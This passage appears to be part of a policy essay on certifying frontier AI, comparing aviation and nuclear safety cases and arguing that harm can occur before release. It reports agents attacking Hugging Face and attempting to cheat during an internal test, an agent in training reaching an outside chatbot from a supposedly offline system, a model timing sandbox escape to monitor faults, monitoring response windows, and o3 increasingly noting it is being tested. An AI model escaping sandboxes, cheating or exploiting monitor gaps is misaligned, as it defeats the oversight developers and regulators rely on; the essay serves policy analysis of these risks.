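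Engineers also estimate the chance of accidents they have never seen by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, but this requires the failures to be independent. Birds can violate this assumption by disabling two engines at once, but they do so by accident. A model that tried to escape from a sandbox only when it noticed a fault in the monitor would make the sandbox and the monitor fail together far more often than the calculation predicts.

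The comparison with aviation fails entirely for these risks, because aviation's standards became reliable through repeated correction after accidents. Nuclear regulation may be a better model, since an operator has to make a safety case, an argument that the plant is safe, and keep it valid throughout the plant's life. But a convincing nuclear safety case relies on a theory that lets engineers calculate how a reactor behaves, and AI developers have no such theory for their systems.

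A critic can raise this objection against any new technology by imagining a large enough disaster, and no test can measure the chance of an event that has never occurred. The objection should therefore apply only where testers have found an ability that could plausibly lead to such a disaster. Aviation's methods would still suit more ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice or damaged files.

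### Harm before release

A regulator can take years to certify an aircraft because the aircraft is harmless while it is parked. Test flights are dangerous, but mainly to the crew. A frontier model could do harm before its release, because it may run programs and use tools during training, and employees may give it real work long before customers can use it.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how much can go wrong at this stage. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long tasks that a limited number of staff had been using. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement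 learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from a system that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models. It restarted on 1 October without live internet access and gave its agents a collection of saved web pages instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company had earlier kept a few limited connections for purposes such as record-keeping. Other agents that it assigned to attack those connections found weaknesses in almost every one.

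A certificate required only at release would not have prevented any of these incidents. It would also not cover models that a company never releases. METR estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and thezvi points out that this estimate was for an internal model, not Mythos 5.2.

Regulators could move the check earlier, as *Certified Safe* proposes with its permission to train. Aviation has a precedent in the experimental permit, which lets a manufacturer test an aircraft away from passengers and crowded places. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence that the company has adopted for itself: research in a sandbox, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has also required safeguards during development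 for models that reach its highest risk threshold, whether or not the company plans to release them.

An experimental permit is harder to enforce on a model than on an aircraft. A test aircraft has to land when its fuel runs low, and people on the ground can see where it is. Software that escapes a sandbox can act anywhere on the internet, so the permit depends on constant monitoring. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

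If the staff took up to an hour to respond, they could still interrupt an attack that took days, like the attempts to cheat in the Hugging Face incident, but they would be too late to stop an agent from sending one damaging command. The sandbox therefore has to contain the agent at least until the staff respond, and the September incident shows that a developer can be wrong about whether it will.

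Outside evaluators could also observe a model's training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that they examine the model's behaviour during training, before release and in use, and look for the training data that caused any worrying change. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested in 2% of cases early in a period of training and in more than 20% later. An evaluator who saw only the finished model could measure the final rate but couldn't tell when it began to rise or what the developer had changed at the time.

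Certifying only the finished product cannot prevent harm that occurs before release. The rest of the certification process can move to an earlier stage, but so far developers authorize their own training. OpenAI decided when to pause its training in September and when the new safeguards were good enough to resume.
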